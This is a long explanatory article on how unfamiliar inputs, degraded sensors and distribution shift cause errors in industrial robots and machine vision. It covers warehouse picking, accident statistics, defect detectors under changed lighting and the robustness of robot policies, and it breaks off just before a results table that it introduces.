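# Unfamiliar inputs, degraded sensors and outdated training data as hazards in industrial robots and machine vision

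## What makes an input unfamiliar to a robot?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm or a driverless vehicle, that moves or works on goods in a factory, warehouse, mine or farm. Machine vision is the use of cameras and software to guide such machines or inspect products. For decades most robots needed little machine vision. A welding arm on a car line follows the same stored path every cycle, a clamp holds each door panel in the same place, and a fence keeps people out. If a panel sits two centimetres off, the arm welds in the wrong place. The engineers who wrote the program can list in advance nearly everything the arm will do.

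Many newer machines contain learned components, parts of the software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. A learned component may choose where an arm grips a parcel, judge whether a casting has a crack, work out where a driverless truck can drive, or detect people in camera images so that the truck stops for them. To train a component to recognise cracks, engineers collect labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels.

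A vision model tends to work well on images like those it was trained on. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD), and a model can go wrong on them with no outward sign. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no generally agreed definition of OOD and often leaves its meaning implicit.

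### From camera image to motion

Bin picking means taking single items out of a jumbled heap. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes an Amazon cell in which an arm lifts one item from a full bin and places it in a tray on a conveyor belt. Amazon has published more about a similar robot, the parcel-sorting arm Robin, which picks from a heap on a conveyor rather than a bin. Amazon says it has more than 1,000 of these arms. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet handles up to 6 million packages a day.

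*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how a package-picking robot processes an image. A colour camera at the top of the cell points straight down at the heap, and a depth image records how far away each surface is. A neural network outlines each package and labels it by type, such as rigid box or soft bag. The software then uses the outlines and depth data to compute how tall each package is, how flat its surface is, which way that surface faces and which neighbours lie higher or lower.

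The software then considers candidate picks, each of which specifies a contact point in space, an angle for the tool and a set of suction cups to switch on. For a pick p in a scene x, the software gathers the relevant measurements into a list of numbers, φ(x, p). A second learned model, built from many small decision trees, uses that list to estimate the probability that the pick will succeed. The software ranks the picks by this estimate and checks each in turn to see whether the arm can reach it without a collision. The arm carries out the first pick that passes, and the cycle starts again.

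This cell has two learned components, and the second depends on the first. If the outlining network draws a single outline around two boxes, the height, flatness and centre describe an object that does not exist, but the ranking model still returns a probability for it. The collision check offers little protection because it tests whether the arm can reach a point, not whether the object there is a single box.

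### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. The standard account writes x for the input, y for the correct answer and p(x, y) for how often each pairing turns up. That joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the chance of each answer given the input, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs for a given answer. The three textbook forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

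In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct labels, p(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a plant replaces the lamps over its inspection station and every casting now looks bluer. A cracked casting should still be labeled as cracked, but its image now differs from those in the training set. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) also classifies a degrading sensor as a change in p(x).

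In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a bad batch from a supplier might raise the share of cracked castings from 1% to 10%, though the cracks look the same as last month's. Suppose a faint grey mark appears on half of all cracked castings and 5% of sound ones. A marked casting has about a 9% chance of being cracked at the old rate and about a 53% chance at the new one. A model that learned to pass marked castings was right about 91% of the time at the old rate, but is now wrong on more than half of them, even though none of the images looks unusual.

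Robin's engineers deliberately introduced a label shift into its training data. Failed picks are rare, so Li and colleagues oversampled them until they made up about 15% of the main training set (59,646 failures against 335,226 successes). *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) later reported a missed-pick rate of 2.23% for the baseline method in test cells modelled on Robin. A model trained on the oversampled set will tend to underestimate every pick's chance of success. This does little harm to ranking, because a pure label shift multiplies the odds of success for every pick by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. It would matter a good deal if someone used the same estimate to decide when to stop the arm.

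In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same image can have a different correct answer. If a customer tightens its tolerance, a scratch that passed in March is a reject in April. The cause can also be something the camera never records. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Robin's success model has no measurement of how weight is distributed inside a package. If a shipper starts packing dense metal parts at one end of the same carton, a successful lift becomes less likely, but inspecting the images alone would not reveal the change.

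Papers use "label shift" for two different kinds of change. Sinha and colleagues illustrate it with a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians, which fits the formula. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates it with a class of object that was absent from training. The two cases need different treatment because a model can in principle correct for a new mix of known classes, but it cannot correctly name an object whose class is not among its labels.

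All three forms describe populations rather than single inputs. One crushed parcel among normal ones is an anomaly, and it takes many samples to show that a distribution has shifted, as *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* stresses. When the shift builds up gradually during operation, engineers call it drift.

### Where a model is competent

Population statistics are of limited help to a robot arm about to grip one particular parcel. Sinha and colleagues therefore consider functional uncertainty alongside distribution shift. They focus on a particular model's "domain of competence", meaning the inputs on which its predictions can be trusted, and treat differences between datasets as secondary. Even when training and working conditions match exactly, a model may do badly on rare inputs because any finite training set contains few of them.

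A vision model's competence also depends on what it is used for. A ragged outline around a parcel would score poorly in an image-labelling contest, but it is good enough for a robot whose suction cups still land on flat cardboard. Sinha and colleagues suggest scoring a drone's vision model by how well the drone lands.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this view by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer. Two models with the same training data will usually have different scopes. Nobody can compute the full scope without already knowing every correct answer, but the definition avoids the vagueness of "unlike the training data". To show that vagueness, the researchers brightened a standard set of small photographs in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2%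 and 37.9%. These figures don't establish at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution.

A network can misclassify familiar inputs and correctly classify unfamiliar ones. The same network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set, which are the most familiar inputs it could have. Guérin and colleagues then imagined a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and counted the errors it would miss. Across 18 experiments where the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector would have caught a median of less than 93% of the network's mistakes. The rest were on familiar images. The results were worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of known objects. These experiments used image benchmarks, not robots, so the percentages will not carry over to a factory, but I see no reason why the effect would disappear there.

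A model can also be correct on unfamiliar inputs, as an aviation test shows. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a model to find runways in synthetic landing images and then corrupted its test set with fog and noise that were foreign to the training data. By a strict criterion, the model erred on about 20% of the clean images, 29% of those with the heaviest artificial fog and 82% of those with the heaviest random noise. Although both corruptions were unfamiliar, the fog raised the error rate far less than the noise did.

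During Robin's early deployment, its team made some use of the competence view. Wessling reported for The Robot Report that images on which the robot had low confidence went automatically to human annotators and then into the training set. This helps with those images but misses confident mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues describe as common on out-of-distribution data.

### Outside the specification, missing from the data, or badly learned

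A manufacturer needs to know why a model is incompetent on some input, because different causes need different remedies. Hodge and colleagues use a diagram of nested regions to separate the causes. The outermost region, W, is everything the machine could ever encounter. Inside W is C, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the stated set of conditions in which the makers intend the machine to work safely. Inside C is M, the part of the ODD that the model covers. M does not fill C, because nobody manages to collect data on everything a specification allows. M also has holes, marked B, caused by faults in the model's structure or training procedure.

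Their example is a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign with only a few training images lies in the gap between C and M. A sign lies in B if the model failed to learn it because the developers tuned the model for the best overall score.

The same division applies to parcels. A robot cell's specification might cover sealed cartons and padded mailers that are dry, weigh up to 15 kg and are handled under the hall's own lighting.

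- A car tyre arrives with an address label stuck to it. The tyre is outside the ODD, and accuracy on cartons says nothing about it. The remedy lies upstream, with whoever should have diverted the tyre to a manual line.
- A glossy black mailer arrives. The specification allows it, but the team took its training images in a season when customers shipped in white and brown, and the model reads the dark shape as a gap between parcels. Here the remedy is more data.
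- Two plain brown cartons arrive, lying flush against each other. The training set holds thousands of such pairs, correctly labelled, and the model still draws one outline around both. More of the same pictures may not help, and the engineers may have to change the model or the way they train it.

Gaps of the second type often come from how a team gathered its data. Robin's earlier hand-written rules favoured picks near the centre of a package, so almost all the picks in the historical record were there. A model trained only on that record has little basis for rating a pick near an edge, even on an ordinary carton. Li and colleagues built a second training set in which about 41,000 of the 395,000 examples came from picks spread across the package surface.

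Hodge and colleagues count the badly learned regions as OOD with respect to the model. Dario and colleagues make a similar three-way split but reserve "OOD" for inputs inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, and they call the brown-carton case an in-distribution error. Their usage is clearer because it does not label something the model has processed thousands of times as unfamiliar. They also found that the regions do not nest as neatly in practice as in diagrams. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images in a public training set fell inside the landing system's ODD.

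### Wrong predictions, failed tasks and hazards

A wrong prediction is an output that differs from the truth, such as "soft bag" for a rigid box. A failed task is a job that the machine did not complete. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Each can occur without the others. Robin may classify a box as a bag and still lift it cleanly. It may also correctly estimate a 95% chance of success and still drop the parcel, because about one in twenty such attempts fails. An arm that places every parcel correctly is still a hazard to a technician standing in its path.

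In the 2025 trial, Li and colleagues measured failed tasks for two methods over a million picks each. The baseline missed 2.23% of its picks and the improved method missed 1.80%. The rate at which the arm took more than one parcel was slightly higher with the improved method, at 0.89% compared with 0.84%. With either method, the software found no feasible pick in about another 4.5% of cases. Most of these failures only cause delay. The robot tries again if a parcel falls back on the belt, but a parcel that falls outside the belt may be damaged or block the cell, and a person has to deal with it.

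Failed tasks can create hazards by bringing people closer to the robot. Robin works in restricted areas for safety reasons, according to Vision Systems Design's *Amazon Testing Robotic Arm that Identifies Individual Products*, so a dropped parcel normally lands where nobody is standing. This separation protects people however badly the model performs. But when someone has to approach the machine to deal with a failure, their safety depends on the procedures and devices that keep the arm still.

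If a driverless truck shares its aisles with workers and relies on a learned person detector to brake, a wrong prediction can lead to an injury within a second or two. The severity of a miss depends on where and when it happens. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, for which failing to detect an unknown species of bird far away matters less than failing to detect a nearby tree. They add that at high speed a single missed image can make it impossible to avoid an obstacle. An accuracy figure may count a misread parcel label and a missed person as equal errors, although the first may lose a parcel and the second may kill someone.

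Unfamiliarity alone is a poor measure of danger. A carton with a new seasonal print is unlike anything in the training set, but a robot arm will probably lift it like any other carton. A worker in a standard yellow vest crouching beside a pallet may resemble hundreds of training images, yet a driverless truck will keep moving if its detector misses that worker.

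## How often has this hurt people at work?

Robots have killed dozens of workers in the United States since the late 1970s. In the accidents that investigators describe in detail, the robot was usually running its normal program while somebody stood within its reach. Published statistics do not show how often a learned component's mistake has injured a worker, because the people who compile them do not record whether the machine had a learned component.

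### Repair, programming and setup

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote the manual *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* for its inspectors. It cites studies from Sweden and Japan which found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, while people are installing, testing, programming or repairing the machine. These jobs bring people within reach of the robot's arm, sometimes with the power on. The finding is old, since an earlier OSHA directive states it in almost the same words and calls the studies recent.

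Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, cite a Swedish series of 36 accidents. Of these, 14 happened in normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setup, so neither group made up a majority.

Newer figures from South Korea support OSHA's view more firmly. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, but these too involved abnormal tasks, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the machine.

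*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes the 1979 death of Robert Williams, a worker at an American car plant, as the country's first robot-related death. An arm that retrieved parts struck him and kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. Sanderson and colleagues summarise four early deaths in Japan. In one, which appears to be Kenji Urada's in 1981, a repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and it pushed him into a grinding machine.

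Sanderson and colleagues investigated a July 1984 death in the United States for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's research institute for workplace safety. A die-casting operator with 15 years' experience entered the working area of a robot that lifted castings from a machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press. The safety rails around the cell left gaps of 19 and 32 inches. Coworkers thought he had gone in with an air hose to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post meant to stop the arm if it swung out of control. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because its program was still driving it along its path, and he died five days later. The company then replaced the rails with a fence that closed the gaps.

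In one of OSHA's examples, a contractor cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its path, and the robot struck the contractor. Nothing in the account suggests that the sensor's reading was wrong. OSHA's list of possible causes includes missing safeguards and a failure to consider lockout (cutting a machine's power and locking the switch so that nobody can restart it).

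### What the counts include

Layne found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 by searching the federal census of work deaths for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then reading each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Fixed robots were involved in 34 of the deaths and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power. The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 cases and specify the task in 17 of them. Twelve of those 17 workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

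If a learned component's mistake jams a cell, and the robot then restarts and kills someone clearing the jam, the census will record only a death during maintenance. I know of no evidence that this happened in any of Layne's cases, most of which appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

The total of 41 is uncertain. Layne believes it is an undercount because the census had no separate code for robots and a keyword search misses descriptions that use other words. NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Since the total of 41 covers a longer period, the two totals must differ in what they count as a robot accident. Even the first American death can be overlooked. In 1986, Sanderson and colleagues described the 1984 death as the first publicly documented one in the country,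 although Williams had died in 1979.

Non-fatal injuries are much more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. About 85% involved medical care only or no more than seven days away from work. Some had little to do with how the robot behaved: 222 came from overexertion and similar strain, such as lifting a robot component, and 114 from falls, slips and trips.

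The number of robot-related claims received by Ohio's insurer fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think that newer safety standards may have helped, but they lacked reliable employee counts, so they could not calculate injury rates. They also had no count of the robots in use. It is therefore unclear whether working near a robot became safer.

They also class 815 claims, about three-quarters, as involving collaborative applications. This category includes applications such as assembly, welding and material handling, and the data begin in 2001, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people have been injured by collaborative robots, or "cobots", the newer machines that companies sell for work beside people without a fence.

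### The death at Goseong

In November 2023, news outlets reported that a robot in South Korea had killed a man after mistaking him for a box of vegetables. If the reports are accurate, a perception error caused a workplace death.

The accident happened at about 7:45 pm on 7 November, at a plant in Goseong county that sorts and packs peppers for export. The man was in his forties and worked for a company that installs industrial robots. He had come to check whether the machine, one of two at the plant that lift boxes of peppers onto pallets, was working properly. It gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries.

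The next day, Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed the robot's sensor had recognised the man as a box. By 9 November the police account had changed. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an Associated Press report, quotes Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the Goseong police station, as saying that the robot "wasn't an advanced, artificial intelligence-powered robot", only a machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. A second police official, who asked not to be named, said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," he added. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carries the same quotations, so it should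 not count as separate confirmation.

The later account deserves more weight because it is based on video, but it does not establish the cause. Police gave it as a preliminary statement while they were examining whether a machine defect or human error was involved.

If the official was right, the sensor correctly detected the box the man was holding, but nothing stopped the arm from closing on him as well. He needed a separate device that stopped the arm when a person came near, or a way to test the sensor with the arm unable to move. A more accurate box detector would not have saved him. If the first report was right, a simple sensor responded to a man as it would to a box. That would be a perception failure, but if the machine was as Kang described it, the failure would be weak evidence about learned models.

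Other recent Korean accidents also involved people attending to a machine. The Star reports that a robot seriously injured a worker who was examining it in Gunsan in March 2023. Asia Business Daily reports that a robot arm killed a woman in Jangseong when a colleague accidentally started the equipment she was cleaning. The same newspaper says industrial robots injured or killed 355 people nationwide from 2011 to 2020, including 29 deaths.

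Lawsuits call for as much care as first-day news reports. Ronald Adams died at a plant owned by the carmaker Stellantis in April 2025, and a lawsuit followed. Its allegations are one side's account and are not findings about what the machine did.

### Robots that share the floor with people

Perception errors are more likely to matter with mobile robots than in a fenced cell, because a mobile robot usually has to detect people and obstacles for itself. Mobile robots account for seven of the 41 deaths in Layne's study and 64 of the 1,076 Ohio claims. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), by Sanders, Şener and Chen, found a larger share among severe injuries reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Mobile robots were involved in 23 of its 77 accidents, and the injuries were mainly broken legs and feet. The three sources cover different periods and injury severities, so the larger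 share is weak evidence that mobile robots are becoming more dangerous.

The analysis recommends collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. This suggests a gap in what existing protective systems can detect, but it is not evidence that a learned model made a mistake in any particular accident.

The best-described warehouse case comes from Washington State, where Layne reports that a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it. Business Insurance mentions what may be the same accident and identifies the debris as a piece of plastic that was interfering with the robot's operation. The plastic could have been blocking a sensor or jamming a wheel or fork. Layne groups the case with others in which nobody had properly shut down or locked out the machine, which explains how the forklift could move with someone in front of it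 but does not establish that its perception failed.

A mobile robot can injure someone even when recognition is not at issue. In an Ohio claim, an employee working on an automated guided vehicle reached underneath it for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand.

In the Ohio data, agriculture, forestry and fishing produced only five claims, transportation, warehousing and utilities four, and mining none. These counts are little evidence of the risk in those industries, because the state insurer does not cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and are the most likely to run big robot fleets. The data also stop in 2020, so they don't cover the humanoid robots now entering workplaces.

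Layne expects perception to matter more as driverless trucks, forklifts and construction machines spread. He writes that these machines need better sensors and AI to distinguish objects of the same colour and to cope with poor weather or low light. These are reasonable concerns about machines heavy and fast enough to kill, although his 41 cases provide no way to test them.

### Why the record is thin

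Fences keep most of an enclosed robot's errors from injuring people. Accident data can't be used to estimate how many robots work behind fences, because fenced robots are less likely to appear in it. Of the Ohio claims, 336 involved uncaged robots and 150 involved caged ones. The reviewers could not tell whether the robot was caged in the other 590.

Another reason is that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics builds its injury statistics from written answers on OSHA forms. The questions cover what the employee was doing just before the incident, what happened, what the injury was and what object or substance caused it. Suppose a driverless truck breaks a worker's leg because its person detector missed him. The form would record that he was walking down an aisle, that an industrial truck struck him and that his leg was broken. The answers could be the same if the truck had hit him because its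 brakes were worn.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since revised its coding system to reflect changing technologies and to record more about the worker's activity and location. Layne notes that the bureau was considering a separate code for robots, which would remove the need for keyword searches. That code would make robot accidents easier to count, but it would not identify those in which a model was wrong.

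Classifying the causes of accidents can also hide the machine's part in them. Lee and colleagues sort the direct causes of the 369 Korean accidents into unsafe behaviour and unsafe conditions, and put 237 under behaviour. A worker who reaches into a moving cell to free a jammed part would count as unsafe behaviour whether the jam came from a worn gripper or from a model that misread the part. That label may be fair to the worker's action, but it doesn't help an engineer find out why the worker had to reach in.

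To establish that an unfamiliar input caused an accident, investigators would need the camera or lidar data from just before it, the model's output, the command the machine then carried out, and details of what the model's training data contained. Claim descriptions in Ohio are one to three sentences long. Suresh and colleagues suggest that reports should at least give the robot's model number. For learned components, the software version would also matter, since two identical trucks may run different software. Regulators' files on road vehicles, including the Tesla visibility investigation and the Waymo recalls, contain more detail about what the software did.

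The American datasets omit near misses. They include only cases involving a death, a severe injury or a compensation claim, so a truck that stops a few centimetres from a worker does not appear in them. The company may have a complete recording of the event, including what the detector registered, but outsiders learn of it only if the company publishes it. Until more of that material is public, the lack of confirmed cases in the injury statistics is not evidence that learned perception is safe around people, or that it has caused a lot of hidden harm.

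## How does an unfamiliar input become a wrong action?

Injury reports rarely contain enough detail to trace an accident to a model's error. In a laboratory or simulator, researchers can study more directly how an error leads to a wrong action by changing the lighting, the camera or the object and recording what the machine does.

### Confident labels for unknown objects

A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list, such as rigid box, soft bag and envelope for parcels. It computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If someone puts a car tyre on the belt, the shares still add up to 100%, because the list has no "none of these" label. If the tyre's dark, rounded outline gives soft bag a clear lead, soft bag may receive a share of 95%. That share measures only how soft bag scored against box and envelope, not whether the tyre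 looks like any bag in the training set. This is one source of the confident mistakes that Sinha and colleagues describe.

Engineers can add a fourth label, "other", and train the model on photographs of stray objects. This helps with the kinds of objects they thought to include. If the photographs show only tools and broken pallets, the tyre may still end up among the bags.

A model can also learn to identify an object by its surroundings, because training strengthens its response to any feature that goes with the label, even one outside the object. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot that identifies cooking items partly by the kitchen around them and fails to recognize a pan on a sofa. In a factory, suppose every training photograph of a cracked casting came from a station with a stained conveyor belt. The model could score very well by detecting the stain. Test images from the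 same station would not reveal the mistake, which would appear only when the plant replaced the belt.

### From a missed person to a moving truck

Unlike a classifier, an object detector must also locate the objects in an image. It typically proposes many candidate boxes, scores each one for every class it has learned, and discards those that score below a threshold. Training usually treats anything unlabelled as background, so the network learns to give it low scores. It may also give low scores to a kind of object it never learned. The detector then returns no box and no low-confidence warning, so its output is the same as for an empty aisle.

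In a hypothetical example with invented but plausible numbers, a driverless truck is moving down an aisle at 2 metres per second, and its camera takes ten images a second. Five metres ahead, a worker is carrying a large sheet of foam board that hides most of his body, and the detector finds him in only some of the images.

A tracker links the detections from image to image into moving objects. To stop reflections from triggering the brakes, the engineers require three detections in a row before the tracker confirms an object. The planner receives only confirmed objects. If none is in the aisle, it commands the truck to drive straight ahead at full speed, and the motor controller carries out that command accurately. If the truck brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop. After 1.5 seconds it has covered 3 of the 5 metres, and from then on even a perfect detection comes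 too late for it to stop in time.

If the detector has an independent 50% chance of finding the worker in each of those 15 images, there is still about a one in three chance that it will never find him in three consecutive images. The real odds are probably worse because the images are not independent. The worker looks almost the same from one image to the next, so whatever made the detector miss him once will tend to make it miss him again. Sinha and colleagues point out that, in general, the usual assumption of independent inputs does not hold for robots acting over time.

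A wrong label can do similar damage. If the detector classifies the worker as a pallet, the planner may treat him as stationary and steer past him with little clearance. In both cases the tracker, planner and controller work as designed, which is why Sinha and colleagues want engineers to evaluate the whole decision system and build safeguards that keep a perception error from becoming a system failure. One such safeguard would be a laser scanner that stops the truck whenever anything solid enters a set zone, without having to identify the object.

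### Defect detectors under a different lamp

A factory usually has thousands of photographs of good parts and few of defective ones, so many inspection systems train only on good parts and flag whatever differs from them. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. An existing large vision network, trained on general images, converts each small square of a good part's image into a list of numbers describing the square's appearance. The system stores a varied selection of these lists. When a new part arrives, the system measures how far each square's list is from the nearest stored one and marks the distant squares as defects.

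To set the threshold, Roming and colleagues hold back an eighth of the good images. They find the distance that 95% of the values in those images fall below, then multiply it by 1.3 to 1.5. The images were all taken under normal lighting, so the threshold doesn't account for other lighting.

Distance from the stored examples does not distinguish a scratch from an unfamiliar shadow. If a lamp dims, good parts may cross the distance threshold, and the machine will push them off the line. A change in light can also hide a scratch, so the machine passes a bad part.

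*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test of this problem, with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, including metal cans, fabric, rice and glass vials. MVTec, the machine-vision company that hosts the dataset, provides one set of test images under regular lighting and another of the same scenes under varied lighting. Since both sets show the same parts and defects, a difference between a model's scores on the two sets comes from the lighting.

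The usual measure is the F1 score, calculated over pixels. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are defective, and recall is the share of defective pixels that the system flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect system scores 100%. In *SuperAD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their 2025 competition entry with several older methods. Roming and colleagues compared the results of their entry to the 2026 competition with those of the leading 2025 entries. The 2026 rules required one design and one set of settings for all eight products.

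| Method | F1, regular lighting (%) | F1, varied lighting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| SuperAD (2025 entry) | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| RoBiS (2025 entry) | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| ISVL (2025 entry) | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| SuperADD (2026 entry) | 57.4 | 54.4 |

MSFlow loses more than half its score when the lighting varies, while SuperADD loses about a twentieth. Roming and colleagues randomly brighten and darken their training images by up to 20% and use a newer, much larger vision network than Zhang and colleagues did. The comparison does not show how much each change helped.

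Scores for some objects fall much more than the averages suggest. SuperADD's score on metal cans falls from 11.6% to 0.4%, while its score on rice rises slightly. RoBiS's score on fabric falls from 87% to 73%. The varied set includes some images with lighting like that in the training set, so the averages probably understate the loss under unfamiliar lighting.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results separately for each lighting condition. INP-Former rebuilds a defect-free version of each image and treats the areas it rebuilds badly as defects. The paper tests two variants of the model and measures AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Underexposure lowered AUROC by 2.6 and 4.0 percentage points, while overexposure raised it by about one point. One unusual lighting condition, used only for vials, raised it by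 6.7 and 12 points but made the models worse at locating the defect. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a plant that tests its system only under brighter light would learn little about how it performs under dimmer light.

Viewpoint also matters. For *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) photographed 999 specimens from 12 angles under 10 lighting set-ups, producing 119,880 images. Dinomaly, a leading method, reached an AUROC of 99.6% on the original MVTec AD collection, the predecessor of MVTec AD 2, but only 81.3% on single images from the new collection. The new collection contains different objects and smaller defects, so the 18-point gap can't be attributed to angle and lighting alone.

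Some of the images may not have contained enough information for any method to find the defect. Cao and colleagues trained a separate detector on labelled defects to find out which defects were visible. On average, it reliably found the defect in about three-quarters of the images of defective specimens, and the 81.3% score already excludes the remaining images. More training on single photographs will not help a model find a scratch that the camera cannot resolve from that angle. In a related test, Dinomaly's AUROC rose from 88.3% on single images to 93.0% when it combined all 120 images of a specimen. A second lamp or camera angle may therefore help an inspection station more than a better model.

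Backgrounds can mislead these systems too. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of the original MVTec AD images with random textures but kept the products and defects. Common detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. The training images appear to have been altered too, so the experiment probably measures how much clutter hampers the detectors, not what happens when a background changes after training. It still supports the argument in *ISP-AD*, which presents screen-printing images taken on a factory floor, that good results on most public collections overstate how well a method will work in a plant because those collections favour ideal imaging conditions.

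### Why small errors can compound

A robot arm's mistake affects what its camera records next because the arm has moved something, whereas an inspection model's mistake on one casting does not affect the image of the next.

Many robot arms now run on a policy, a function that turns the arm's observations into its next actions. Policies are often trained by imitation, in which people operate the arm by remote control and the model learns to output the action the person took in each situation. Skilled demonstrators usually centre the open gripper over a mug before closing it. If the trained policy stops a centimetre too far left, the next image shows a gripper position that is rare or absent in the training data. The policy may close the gripper anyway and knock the mug over, and no demonstration shows what to do with a mug on its side.

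A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a task takes T steps, and at each step the policy has probability e of choosing a wrong action in situations like those demonstrated. Each step the robot spends off the demonstrated path adds a penalty of 1.

If the robot recovers immediately after every mistake, each mistake costs one step and the expected total is eT.

Now suppose it never recovers. A first mistake at step t spoils that step and all the later ones, which costs T − t + 1. The probability that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most e, so the expected cost is at most

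e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = eT(T + 1)/2

which grows in proportion to eT². Textbook versions often drop the factor of one half and give the bound simply as eT². With e = 0.01 and T = 100, eT is 1 and eT² is 100.

These figures are upper bounds rather than predictions. The bound of 100 is uninformative, because a run of 100 steps cannot have more than 100 bad steps. The sum above gives a tighter bound of 50.5. An exact calculation for a robot that errs with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers gives about 37 bad steps. The formulas are more useful for showing how the number of bad steps can grow with the length of a task. Doubling the length doubles eT but quadruples eT².

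Real robots fall between these extremes. If a robot takes five steps to recover from each mistake, the expected number of steps spent off course is at most about 5eT, or 5 in this example. Engineers can teach recovery by starting some demonstrations from awkward positions, or by having a person take over when the robot makes a mistake and adding those corrections to the training data.

An unfamiliar input raises the error probability from the first step, because e applies only to familiar situations. If a moved camera raises it from 0.01 to 0.05, even a robot that recovers at once from each error makes five bad steps per 100 on average instead of one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists compounding errors and distribution shift among the problems that undermine learned policies in use.

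### Robot policies in altered scenes

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs robot motions. Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, where several models now succeed more than 95% of the time. In most of these tests, the scenes closely match the training demonstrations.

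Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the tasks in seven ways:

- They moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees.
- They started the arm in a different pose.
- They changed the colour, direction and highlights of the light, and switched shadows on or off.
- They put new textures on the walls, table or floor.
- They blurred or distorted the camera images.
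- They added distracting objects or moved the target object.
- They rewrote the instruction without changing the task.

The benchmark has 10,030 variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official rules allow policies to train only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations before being tested on the altered tasks.

Most of the models that Fei and colleagues tested did badly when the camera or the arm's starting pose changed. Three papers report higher scores. *RoboSeed* (2026) tests a VLA called ABot-M0. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) presents MCF-Proto, which describes each motion relative to a local frame that it derives from the current observation, rather than to fixed room coordinates. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, a type of policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the seven changes.

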